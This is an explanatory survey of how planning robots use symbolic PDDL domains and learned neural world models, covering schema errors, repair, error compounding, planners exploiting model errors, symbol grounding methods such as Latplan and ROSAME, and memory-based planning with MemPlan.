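Take the three-block problem again, in which B stands on A, C is on the table and the goal is to have A on C. Suppose the engineer leaves the precondition handempty out of the schema for picking up a block:

```
(:action pickup
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (ontable ?x))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (ontable ?x))
               (not (clear ?x)) (not (handempty))))
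```

The planner now returns a plan with three steps instead of four:

| Step | According to the model | On the real table |
|---|---|---|
| unstack(B,A) | The gripper holds B, and A is clear | The same |
| pickup(A) | The gripper holds both A and B | Impossible, because the gripper is full |
| stack(A,C) | A is on C, so the goal is reached | The robot never gets this far |

A plan validator using the same file would accept this plan. The correct four-step plan is also valid in the faulty model, but a planner that searches for the shortest plan will not return it.

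An engineer could find the mistake before the robot moves by using a program to try to prove that the gripper never holds two blocks, but the engineer has to think of that rule first. The proof fails because pickup now adds holding(x) without requiring an empty gripper.

A missing effect can make a solvable problem look unsolvable. Suppose the unstack schema lacks the effect clear(?y). In the model, A stays covered after the gripper has lifted B off it. The gripper can lift only clear blocks, so the planner finds no way to move A. The planner could even produce a certificate of unsolvability that passes every check. This mistake is harder to notice because the robot never moves, so no observation contradicts the model.

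### Monitoring, replanning and repair

A robot can notice the missing precondition through execution monitoring, which compares the state observed after each action with the state the model predicted. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) examines what to do after a mismatch in hierarchical planning, where a planner breaks large tasks into smaller ones. One method rewrites the domain so that the last action leads to the state the robot observed, then looks for a new plan.

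Replanning is enough if the mismatch was bad luck, such as a slip, but not if the model is wrong. After the failed pickup, the gripper still holds B and A is clear, so the shortest plan under the faulty model is still to pick up A and stack it on C, and a robot that only replans will keep trying this forever.

To escape, the robot has to change the model, and the failure narrows down what to change. Five atoms could be preconditions of pickup(A): clear(A), ontable(A), holding(A), on(A,A) and handempty. The first two were true when the action failed, so they cannot explain the failure. Earlier pickups succeeded while holding(x) and on(x,x) were false, so those cannot be preconditions, which leaves only handempty. If A had instead been glued to the table, the action would have failed with an empty gripper, which would rule out handempty too. The engineer would then know that the failure was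 due either to chance or to something the predicates cannot describe.

Learning conservative preconditions, as SAM does, avoids this mistake but may miss some valid plans. SAM would keep handempty as a precondition because it was true before every successful pickup.

If an engineer knows a domain is incomplete, a planner can look for a plan that works across several possible completions. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) describes an algorithm that uses a teacher's plans to generate these completions. The number of completions grows exponentially with the number of atoms that may be missing, so 20 such atoms allow over a million. In tests with up to three missing predicates, a brute-force version of the algorithm timed out in almost every domain where more than one was missing.

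Larger domains can contain several faults, and different repairs may explain the same failures. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, compared repair methods on 12 competition domains with randomly added or removed preconditions and effects. Each domain came with test plans that had to work and others that had to fail at a particular step. The F1 scores compare the repairs with the planted errors:

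| Method | Tests passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic solver | 100% | 0.49 |
| Language model GLM 5.2, without the tests | 82% | 0.87 |
| Language model DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the tests | 92% | 0.82 |

The symbolic solver finds the smallest set of edits that passes every test and chooses arbitrarily between sets of the same size. Its repaired domain may therefore still be wrong in cases the tests don't cover. Language models can also use the names in the file, for example to infer that an action called "pickup" probably needs an empty gripper. They may also have seen these public domains in training. But GLM 5.2 passed only 6 percent of the tests in one domain, so its repairs need checking. A language model could propose edits while a program runs the tests.

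### How errors build up in a rollout

Suppose a neural model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps. A 40-step rollout is then correct at every step with probability 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, and a 100-step rollout with probability of about 0.37.

Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because they cluster in difficult situations, such as contact between objects. A model that is right at every step of 99 rollouts and wrong at every step of the hundredth also has a per-step accuracy of 0.99, but 99 percent of its rollouts contain no errors. The calculation also treats all errors alike, although some are harmless and others leave the network in a state unlike any in its training data, which makes further errors more likely. In the Two Rooms tests described earlier, most of LeWorldModel's decline came within the first ten steps.

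Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved how much such errors can distort a policy's expected return:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

The terms are:

- V is the policy's expected return in the real environment and V̂ its expected return in the model, for the same starting state.
- γ is the discount factor. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ).
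- ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward for one step.
- ε_T is the largest total difference between the real and predicted probabilities of the next state. Half of it is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place.

If a model has perfect rewards but misplaces 1 percent of the probability at each step, ε_T is 0.02. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100 and the bound is about 50. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible return is 10 and the bound is 0.83. A planner that picks the best policy in the model can lose up to twice the bound compared with the truly best policy, which for γ = 0.99 is almost all of the largest possible return.

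The bound is tight, meaning that some environments reach it. In one, the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, but the model predicts a 1 percent chance at each step of falling into a state with no reward. Most cases will be less extreme. But the bound requires the error to be small in every state, whereas a network's measured accuracy is usually an average over states like those in its training data.

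The older version of this bound gives 99 instead of 50 for the same example. It grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this growth as the reason some studies keep rollouts under about ten steps.

Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, points out that error growth in this theory is no worse than for many model-free methods. Jiang attributes the bad reputation of learned models to training that often minimises the wrong error. The theory is about probabilities, but many networks predict a single next state and are trained to minimise its distance from the real one. If a dropped block lands on the left or the right equally often, the prediction with the smallest squared error is a blend of both images, with two faint blocks,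 and the rollout continues from this impossible state.

More data does not always fix this. In one of Jiang's examples, pictured here as a building, the agent enters one of two rooms at random. In one room the left door gives a reward of 1 and the right door gives 0, and in the other the rewards are swapped. An agent that looks before choosing always gets 1. A wrong model has a single room in which both doors give ½. Under MuZero-style training, this model has an average squared error of ¼, while the true model has an error of ½ because the room it samples matches the real one only half the time. Training therefore favours the wrong model, in which looking first has no value.

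### Why planners find the errors

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that are all worth 10, and the model's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest will typically be about 13.2. With 10 plans, it would be about 11.5. The more plans the planner compares, the more it overestimates the one it chooses.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a neural model of a scene from the video game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing. The researchers then varied how random the model's predictions were and tested each agent in the real game. Scores are the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100:

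| Randomness setting | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest randomness setting, the agent was nearly perfect in the model but did slightly worse in the game than random play, which scored 210. Adding randomness made the model's errors harder to exploit, though too much lowered the score again. The three-step blocks plan is a symbolic example of the same problem, because the planner chose it only due to the missing precondition.

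*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. The paper proves that, across all policies that choose actions with some probability in each state, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. The wrongly ranked policies may differ very little, so the paper also derives a safe horizon:

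H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

Here δ is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong outcomes in any one step, and rewards again lie between 0 and 1. If 1/(1 − γ) is at most the safe horizon H, the model's value for each of two policies is within ε of the true value. For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, H is 11 steps.

Stronger search does not always lead to more exploitation. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares planners that use gradients with planners that use random sampling. For ten-step plans, all overestimated the return by between 2.05 and 2.19, probably mostly because the value estimate was optimistic by design. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small gaps between predicted and actual returns on one control task, and suggests that short rollouts and replanning at every step may explain this.

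### Limiting the damage in neural models

One precaution is to train an ensemble, a set of networks with the same task, and have the planner subtract a penalty from the reward where their predictions disagree. This helps less if all the networks make the same mistake because they lack the same data. Another precaution is to start short rollouts from recorded real states. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, notes that such methods miss any improvement that lies outside the data. Exploring further would mean crashing, so *SAFER* stages failures offline and has an expert annotate them.

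The search can also stay close to familiar actions. *Back on Track* (2026) samples candidate actions around those of an existing policy, which reduces but does not eliminate exploitation of the model.

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured the effect of replanning on 16 simulated robot-arm tasks, which take an expert 16 to 53 steps. The table shows success rates:

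| Rollout length | Target | No new observations | Replanning after every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | Final goal | 23% | 30% |
| 30 steps | Final goal | 36% | 52% |
| 5 steps | Subgoals 5 steps ahead | Not reported | 76% |

Replanning helped in both cases, but more with long rollouts. Short rollouts limit errors, but they keep the planner from checking whether a plan reaches the goal. Even with a perfect simulator as the model, success with five-step rollouts fell from 92 percent when the target was 5 steps away to 41 percent when it was 20 steps away. Nearby subgoals solve this problem, but here they came from an expert's demonstration of the same task.

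None of these precautions corrects the model itself. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner that exploited an error in LeWorldModel, which predicted that a cube would attach to the robot arm even when the grasp missed. The researchers ran the planner, added its failures to the training data, and retrained both the model and the planner. On the harder tasks, this raised success from 83.4 to 88.6 percent. With another neural model, PLDM, two rounds of this process raised success from 66.6 to 84.8 percent.

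### Finding and fixing the fault

| | Symbolic model | Neural model |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | An action fails, or an observed atom differs from the predicted one | Predictions are rarely exact, so someone has to decide how large a difference matters |
| Locating | Often a single atom in one schema | Failures can reveal the kind of situation, but rarely which weights are responsible |
| Fixing | Edit the schema, which corrects it for every object | Collect more data, retrain, and test whether other predictions have become worse |

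The symbolic model is easier to repair if the robot's sensors report atoms correctly and the domain has the right predicates. Retraining, however, doesn't require anyone to diagnose the fault. In the cube example, it needed only recordings of failures.

### Relying on the world instead

In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks proposed avoiding the problem by using the world itself in place of a stored model. His mobile robots were built from independent processes that connected perception directly to action, and they worked without supervision in ordinary offices. A blocks robot of this kind could follow rules such as "if something is on A, lift it off" and "if the gripper holds another block, put it down". It has no prediction to correct, so if a block slips, the robot sees where it landed and continues.

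According to *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review with the same title as Brooks's paper, Brooks later noted that critics often took him to reject all representation. His scepticism was about the assumption, which PDDL makes, that an AI system needs an objective model of individual objects tracked over time.

Looking again works only while the robot can still recover. In planning, a dead end is a state from which the goal is unreachable, and a robot without a model may discover one only by entering it. Chen and colleagues describe the most restricted kind of agent as one that "only lives once", because it cannot reset the world after a mistake. Even a rough model helps such an agent, provided the model includes the danger.

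How far to trust a model therefore depends partly on how much harm a failure would do. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model agents that guess missing facts and plan all the way to the goal with agents that plan only from what they have observed. Both solved similar numbers of problems. When searching for a coin in a building with unknown connections, the guessing agents made far more failed attempts. They needed about 40 percent fewer calls to the language model when they had reliable statistics about the layout, but only slightly fewer without them. The researchers recommend guessing where a mistake is easy to undo, as in web navigation, and caution where it is serious or irreversible, as in a laboratory procedure. Their experiments did not test irreversible mistakes, because a rejected action left the world unchanged.

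## How are symbols connected to images and motor control, and what does that cost?

A robot that plans with PDDL needs two translations that the domain file does not contain. One turns sensor readings into atoms, for example by deciding from a camera image whether clear(C) is true. The other turns an action such as stack(A,C) into motor commands. Both are forms of symbol grounding, the linking of a symbol to the readings or movements it stands for. Neural networks often do this translation, so a robot with a symbolic planner usually has subsymbolic parts too. These parts need training data and make mistakes.

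Someone or something also has to choose the symbols. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai, Kajino and colleagues, 2021) cites the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, who call a system "parasitic" if it only grounds symbols that people gave it. The paper's own system, Latplan, invents its symbols.

### Latplan's unnamed atoms

Asai and Fukunaga (2017) introduced Latplan in an earlier paper with the same main title. Its training data consists of pairs of images that show a scene before and after one action. Nobody labels the actions or anything in the images. The 2021 version builds a planning model as follows:

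1. An encoder turns each image into a string of bits, and a decoder redraws the image from those bits. Training makes the two images as similar as possible.
2. A second network compares the bits before and after each action and sorts the changes into a limited number of groups. Each group becomes an action.
3. The structure of this network allows only effects that STRIPS can express, so a program can read off which bits each action switches on or off.
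4. A network of the same design predicts the earlier state from the later one, which gives the preconditions.
5. A program writes everything out as a PDDL domain.

The user poses a problem by supplying one image of the start and one of the goal. Latplan encodes both, an ordinary planner finds a plan, and the decoder turns each state in the plan into an image. For a sliding puzzle with 15 tiles, the planner found an optimal plan of 14 steps.

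The first step cannot simply round the encoder's outputs to 0 or 1, because rounding gives gradient-based training nothing to work with. Latplan instead computes each bit during training as

z = sigmoid((l + noise) / τ),

where l is the encoder's output and τ is a temperature that falls as training proceeds. Without noise, an output of l = 1 gives z = 0.73 at τ = 1 and more than 0.9999 at τ = 0.1. The values therefore move gradually towards 0 or 1.

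The atoms in the puzzle's domain file are z0 to z199. One action, a1, requires z36 to be true and z16 to be false, among other conditions. The atoms have no meaningful names because training requires only that the decoder can redraw the image from them. The three-block problem has 22 reachable states, so five bits are enough to distinguish them. A five-bit code could number the states in any order, so whether C is clear might depend on all five bits. Latplan uses more bits than the minimum, but nothing in its training makes a bit match a concept that people use.

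The actions have no variables either. A schema for stack applies to any two blocks, whereas a1 describes one fixed pattern of bit changes. If someone adds a fourth block, Latplan has to train again. The newer method in *STRIPS-WM* (2026) learns from images and an arbitrary identifier for each action, and its operators also lack variables.

Latplan keeps the computational advantages of a written model. A planner can calculate heuristics such as LM-cut from the file and find a shortest plan, though it may be shortest only according to the learned model. One of Latplan's simpler versions learned a black-box successor function instead, so the planner could not use these heuristics.

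Some bits are also unstable. If the encoder gives a bit a probability near one half, the bit can flip between two nearly identical images. With five such bits, a single scene could have 32 different codes, and a plan may reach one of them without matching the code of the goal image. Asai and colleagues propose two countermeasures.

### Learning schemas with predicates that people supply

*Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Lifted Action Models from Visual Traces* (Xi, Gould and Thiébaux, 2024) introduces ROSAME, a system that learns readable schemas from images. But people have to supply the predicates, the objects, and the number and types of each action's arguments. Each recording contains the images, the actions with their arguments, and a complete list of atoms for the final state.

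An image network gives each atom a probability of being true. For each action and each predicate that could apply to its arguments, ROSAME holds probabilities for four roles:

- The atom has nothing to do with the action.
- The action makes it true.
- The action requires it and leaves it true.
- The action requires it and makes it false.

ROSAME uses these roles to predict the next state, then compares the prediction with the image network's output for the next image. At the end of the recording, it compares the prediction with the known final state. Suppose several recordings end with a stack action, and their final states show that the upper block is now on the lower one. ROSAME learns this effect and can then apply it to a stack action in the middle of another recording, where the states are unlabelled. The final labels therefore help train the image network on earlier images.

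In tests on six sets of images, with 70 to 2,500 recordings each, ROSAME learned four of the six models exactly. The other two had a few extra preconditions that were redundant but correct. In Towers of Hanoi, for instance, the learned model requires a disc to be resting on something larger before it can move, which is always true.

*Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (Xi, Gould and Thiébaux, 2026) extends ROSAME to learn without action labels. This successor, which Bonet and Geffner call ROSAME-2, adds a network that infers each action from the states before and after it. The network can confuse actions that look much alike, such as picking a block up from the table and unstacking it from another block. The learned schemas may then adapt to the confusion and reinforce it.

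To prevent this, a solver regularly takes three or four recordings and finds states, actions and schemas that obey the STRIPS rules exactly while staying close to the networks' predictions. The networks then use its answers as temporary labels. ROSAME-2 recovered the correct model in all six tests, apart from the names of the actions, which are arbitrary. In two of the tests, the networks recovered it without the solver.

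ROSAME-2 works without action labels, but it needs the full list of atoms for the first and last states of each recording. Each of the 2,000 blocks world recordings had only three steps, with two images between the two labelled states, so there were as many labelled states as images. Longer recordings would need fewer labels per image, but the learned models matched the true ones less closely as the recordings got longer.

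Neither system is designed for images that hide part of the scene. NeSyAM, the method in *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability*, samples whole sequences of states from the first image onwards and favours those that fit the later images and the final state. If the gripper is out of view after pickup(A), a later stack(A,C) can still show that it was holding A.

With random parts of the images masked, NeSyAM correctly identified an average of 88.3 of the 90 preconditions and effects in six domains, while ROSAME identified 61.3. But NeSyAM also adds many conditions that do not belong. The domains contain 101 unrelated pairs of actions and predicates, and even with fully visible images NeSyAM recognised only about 28 of them as unrelated, compared with 96 for ROSAME. Like other methods that learn only from successful actions, NeSyAM cannot always tell a precondition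 from something that just happened to be true when the action was taken.

| Method | Information about actions | Labelled states | Source of the predicates | Schemas with variables? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latplan | None | None | The network | No |
| ROSAME | Names and all arguments | Last | People | Yes |
| ROSAME-2 | Only which kinds of action exist | First and last | People | Yes |
| NeSyAM | Names and all arguments | Last | People | Yes |

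The schemas in the last three rows apply to any number of objects, but the image network may work only for a fixed number. ROSAME's network has one output for each atom, which makes 36 for five blocks, so adding a sixth block would require changing and retraining part of the network. The images in these tests were also simple, either handwritten digits and letters in a grid or computer drawings of puzzles. Bonet and Geffner describe the results of learning from image sequences so far as mixed.

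### How a perception error becomes a fact

A system can learn a correct action model and still misread the scene. In one of its two blocks worlds, ROSAME-2 learned the action schemas without error, but its image network classified 97.81 percent of atoms correctly. If errors were independent, all 36 atoms would be right in only about 45 percent of images. Errors probably cluster, so the true share may be higher, but a single wrong atom in the initial state can spoil a plan.

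The planner also gets no information about how certain the image network was. Suppose B is on A, but the network gives clear(A) a probability of 0.55. With a threshold of one half, clear(A) goes into the PDDL file as a plain fact, just as it would at 0.99. The resulting plan can then pick up A without first removing B. The concept-grounded world model described earlier avoids the threshold by calculating with truth values between 0 and 1.

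Symbols make some of these errors easy to catch. If the file lists both on(B,A) and clear(A), a program can use an invariant of the domain to detect the contradiction and request another image. If the network had also missed on(B,A), there would be no contradiction to detect.

Adding predicates makes errors in reading them from images more likely. *SkillWrapper* (2025) describes a robot system that invents predicates and uses a large pretrained model to judge from images whether they hold. Misread images were a common cause of failure in the paper's comparisons. One alternative method invented too many predicates, which gave the pretrained model more to classify and added redundant preconditions to the learned actions.

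### A planner that gives subtasks to learned policies

A symbolic planner can decide the order of subtasks and leave the movements to learned policies. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this in *SDRL* on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In the first room, the player has to fetch a key and open a door, which takes more than 200 individual actions. The only rewards are 100 points for the key and 300 for the door. Deep Q-learning, which has to find the whole sequence by trial and error, often scores zero.

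SDRL (Symbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning) has three parts:

- The planner uses hand-written rules about six locations, such as the middle platform and the lower right ladder. It proposes a sequence of subtasks, each of which leads from one symbolic state to another.
- The controller learns a policy for each subtask from the screen's pixels. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the subtask's end state and −1 for losing a life.
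- The meta-controller measures how often each policy has succeeded over the last 100 episodes. A subtask below 90 percent gets a large penalty. The planner uses the resulting values to look for a better plan.

The planner initially assigns very high values to untried subtasks, so its plans keep including new ones. Over ten runs, SDRL found a way to the key after about 500,000 samples and reached the full 400 points after about 1.5 million. Hierarchical DQN, which also divides the game into subtasks but has no written rules, did not reach 400 points reliably even after 2.5 million.

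The plans are readable, and SDRL can reuse a policy wherever its subtask occurs. For example, it learned early to climb from the lower right ladder back to the middle platform, and needed that policy only near the end of the final plan. But the neural part still needed over a million samples for one room, and people supplied the predicates, the rules and a program that recognised the player, the ladders and the other objects on the screen. The comparison with hierarchical DQN therefore measures the value of this knowledge, and Lyu and colleagues think part of the advantage came from subtasks that were easier to learn.

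The rules also allowed three subtasks that the controller never learned, including going straight from the lower right ladder to the key. The planner dropped these subtasks because of their penalties and went by way of the lower left ladder. This is a simple way to recover from a wrong abstract model, but failure to learn a subtask does not prove it is impossible. The policy for another subtask reached a success rate of 90 percent and then fell back to zero because its training was unstable.

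### Valid plans that the robot cannot carry out

Robot engineers often use task and motion planning, in which a symbolic planner chooses the actions and a motion planner works out the movements. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that experts typically have to design both the symbols and the movement models by hand. Research on learning some of these parts from data often uses a closely related term, bilevel planning.

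A plan can be correct in the symbolic model and still be impossible for the robot to carry out. In the three-block problem, the gripper puts B on the table and then picks up A. The atom ontable(B) does not specify where on the table B is. If B is right beside A, the gripper's fingers may not fit around A, even though clear(A) is true. The arm might also be unable to reach C, or a lamp might be in the way.

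A typical bilevel planner handles this by searching at both levels:

1. The symbolic planner proposes a sequence of actions.
2. For each action, the system samples details such as a grasp or a place to put the block, and checks in a geometric model whether the movement works.
3. If a sample fails, the system tries another. After a set number of failures, it returns to an earlier action, for instance to put B somewhere else.
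4. If this also fails, the symbolic planner proposes a different sequence.

Checking one action at a time saves many samples. Suppose a plan has four actions, and each random sample for an action has an independent 50% chance of working. Restarting the whole plan after every failure would take 30 samples on average, while keeping the successful steps and resampling only the failed one would take 8. But the choices are often not independent. If B is too close to A, no new grasp for A will help, and the system wastes samples until it goes back to the step that put B down.

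This backtracking takes only computing time as long as it happens in the geometric model. On the real table, the robot would have to move B again, and some actions cannot be undone. A failed search also does not prove that no solution exists, because another sample might have worked.

An engineer can prevent repeated failures by adding a predicate for whether there is room around a block. The planner would then put B elsewhere. *Recover, Discover, Plan* (2026) describes learning such predicates, along with new skills, from a robot's failures. The necessary experience is hard to collect because a robot that tries skills at random rarely meets the conditions for the complicated ones. In the SkillWrapper tests, a method that collected its data by trying skills at random solved only the simplest tasks in most domains.

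### Planning with facts that are out of view

An agent that sees only part of its surroundings has to remember what it saw earlier and plan for objects it has not found yet. But PDDL makes a closed-world assumption, so if a planner's input file lists no mug, it plans as if there is none.

Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *MemPlan*, solve this by writing a new PDDL instance before every step, while the domain stays fixed. Their agent acts in text-based worlds, so a small language model replaces the image network and the motor policy. It turns each description into atoms and each planned action into one of the available commands. The instance contains:

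- the facts the agent has observed so far;
- a placeholder for each object it needs but has not found;
- possible locations for that object, each with a cost for looking there;
- a record of places it has already searched, which the planner must avoid.

The cost of checking a location depends on its relevance score, which ranges from 0 to 1. The cost is 1 for a score of 0.5 or more and 5 for a score of 0.1, so the planner tends to send the agent to more likely places first. The agent carries out only the first action of each plan, then updates its memory and plans again.

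On 134 household tasks in the ALFWorld benchmark, MemPlan was compared with agents in which a language model has a larger role:

| Method | Tasks solved | Average steps | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemPlan | 100% | 6.9 | 0.91 million |
| GPT-5.1 choosing each action | 98.5% | 10.9 | 2.74 million |
| LLM-DP, a planner with facts guessed by a language model | 96% | 13.2 | 0.63 million |

Part of MemPlan's advantage comes from having the domain file. When Song and Hoehndorf gave an older model, GPT-4o, a description of the domain, its success rate rose from 21 to 86 percent without a planner. GPT-5.1 is also several generations old, so current models might do better. MemPlan's lead over GPT-5.1 was wider on cooking tasks in which some actions take effect only after a delay, with MemPlan solving 41 percent and GPT-5.1 solving 25 percent.

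In tests on seven text games, scored so that the full system got 1, removing the placeholders lowered the score to 0.27 because the planner could not refer to anything the agent had not seen. Removing the record of failed searches lowered the score to 0.64, and the agent repeated an average of 12 searches per game. Removing the part that translates actions into commands lowered it to 0.45, with nine invalid commands per game.

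The learned translator needed 17,000 examples of turning text into facts and 9,600 examples of turning actions into commands. The predicates came from existing domain files where available. For the text games, GPT-5.1 wrote the domains in advance, and five of the seven were valid on the first attempt.

MemPlan can also recover when an abstract action has no matching command. In one cooking game, the agent needed a grill to cook a fish but had not found one, so the planner used a placeholder called unknown_grill_1. No available command matched the planned action, so the agent looked around instead, did not record the fish as cooked, and planned again. It later identified a barbecue as the grill and finished the task.

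Memory can make a perception error last longer, though. If the translator misreads a message and records that the mug is not in the cupboard, the planner will not send the agent back there. Song and Hoehndorf suggest lowering the priority of such places instead of excluding them.

An agent can record a guess as a fact in the same way. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues described earlier, some agents wrote their assumptions about unseen rooms directly into the PDDL file. The prompt might include a statistic, such as one room being west of another 83 percent of the time, but a basic PDDL file can only list the connection or omit it. The language models treated such statistics almost as facts. Agents that wrote down only what they had observed also made mistakes, and some failed because they did not update their own location in the file.
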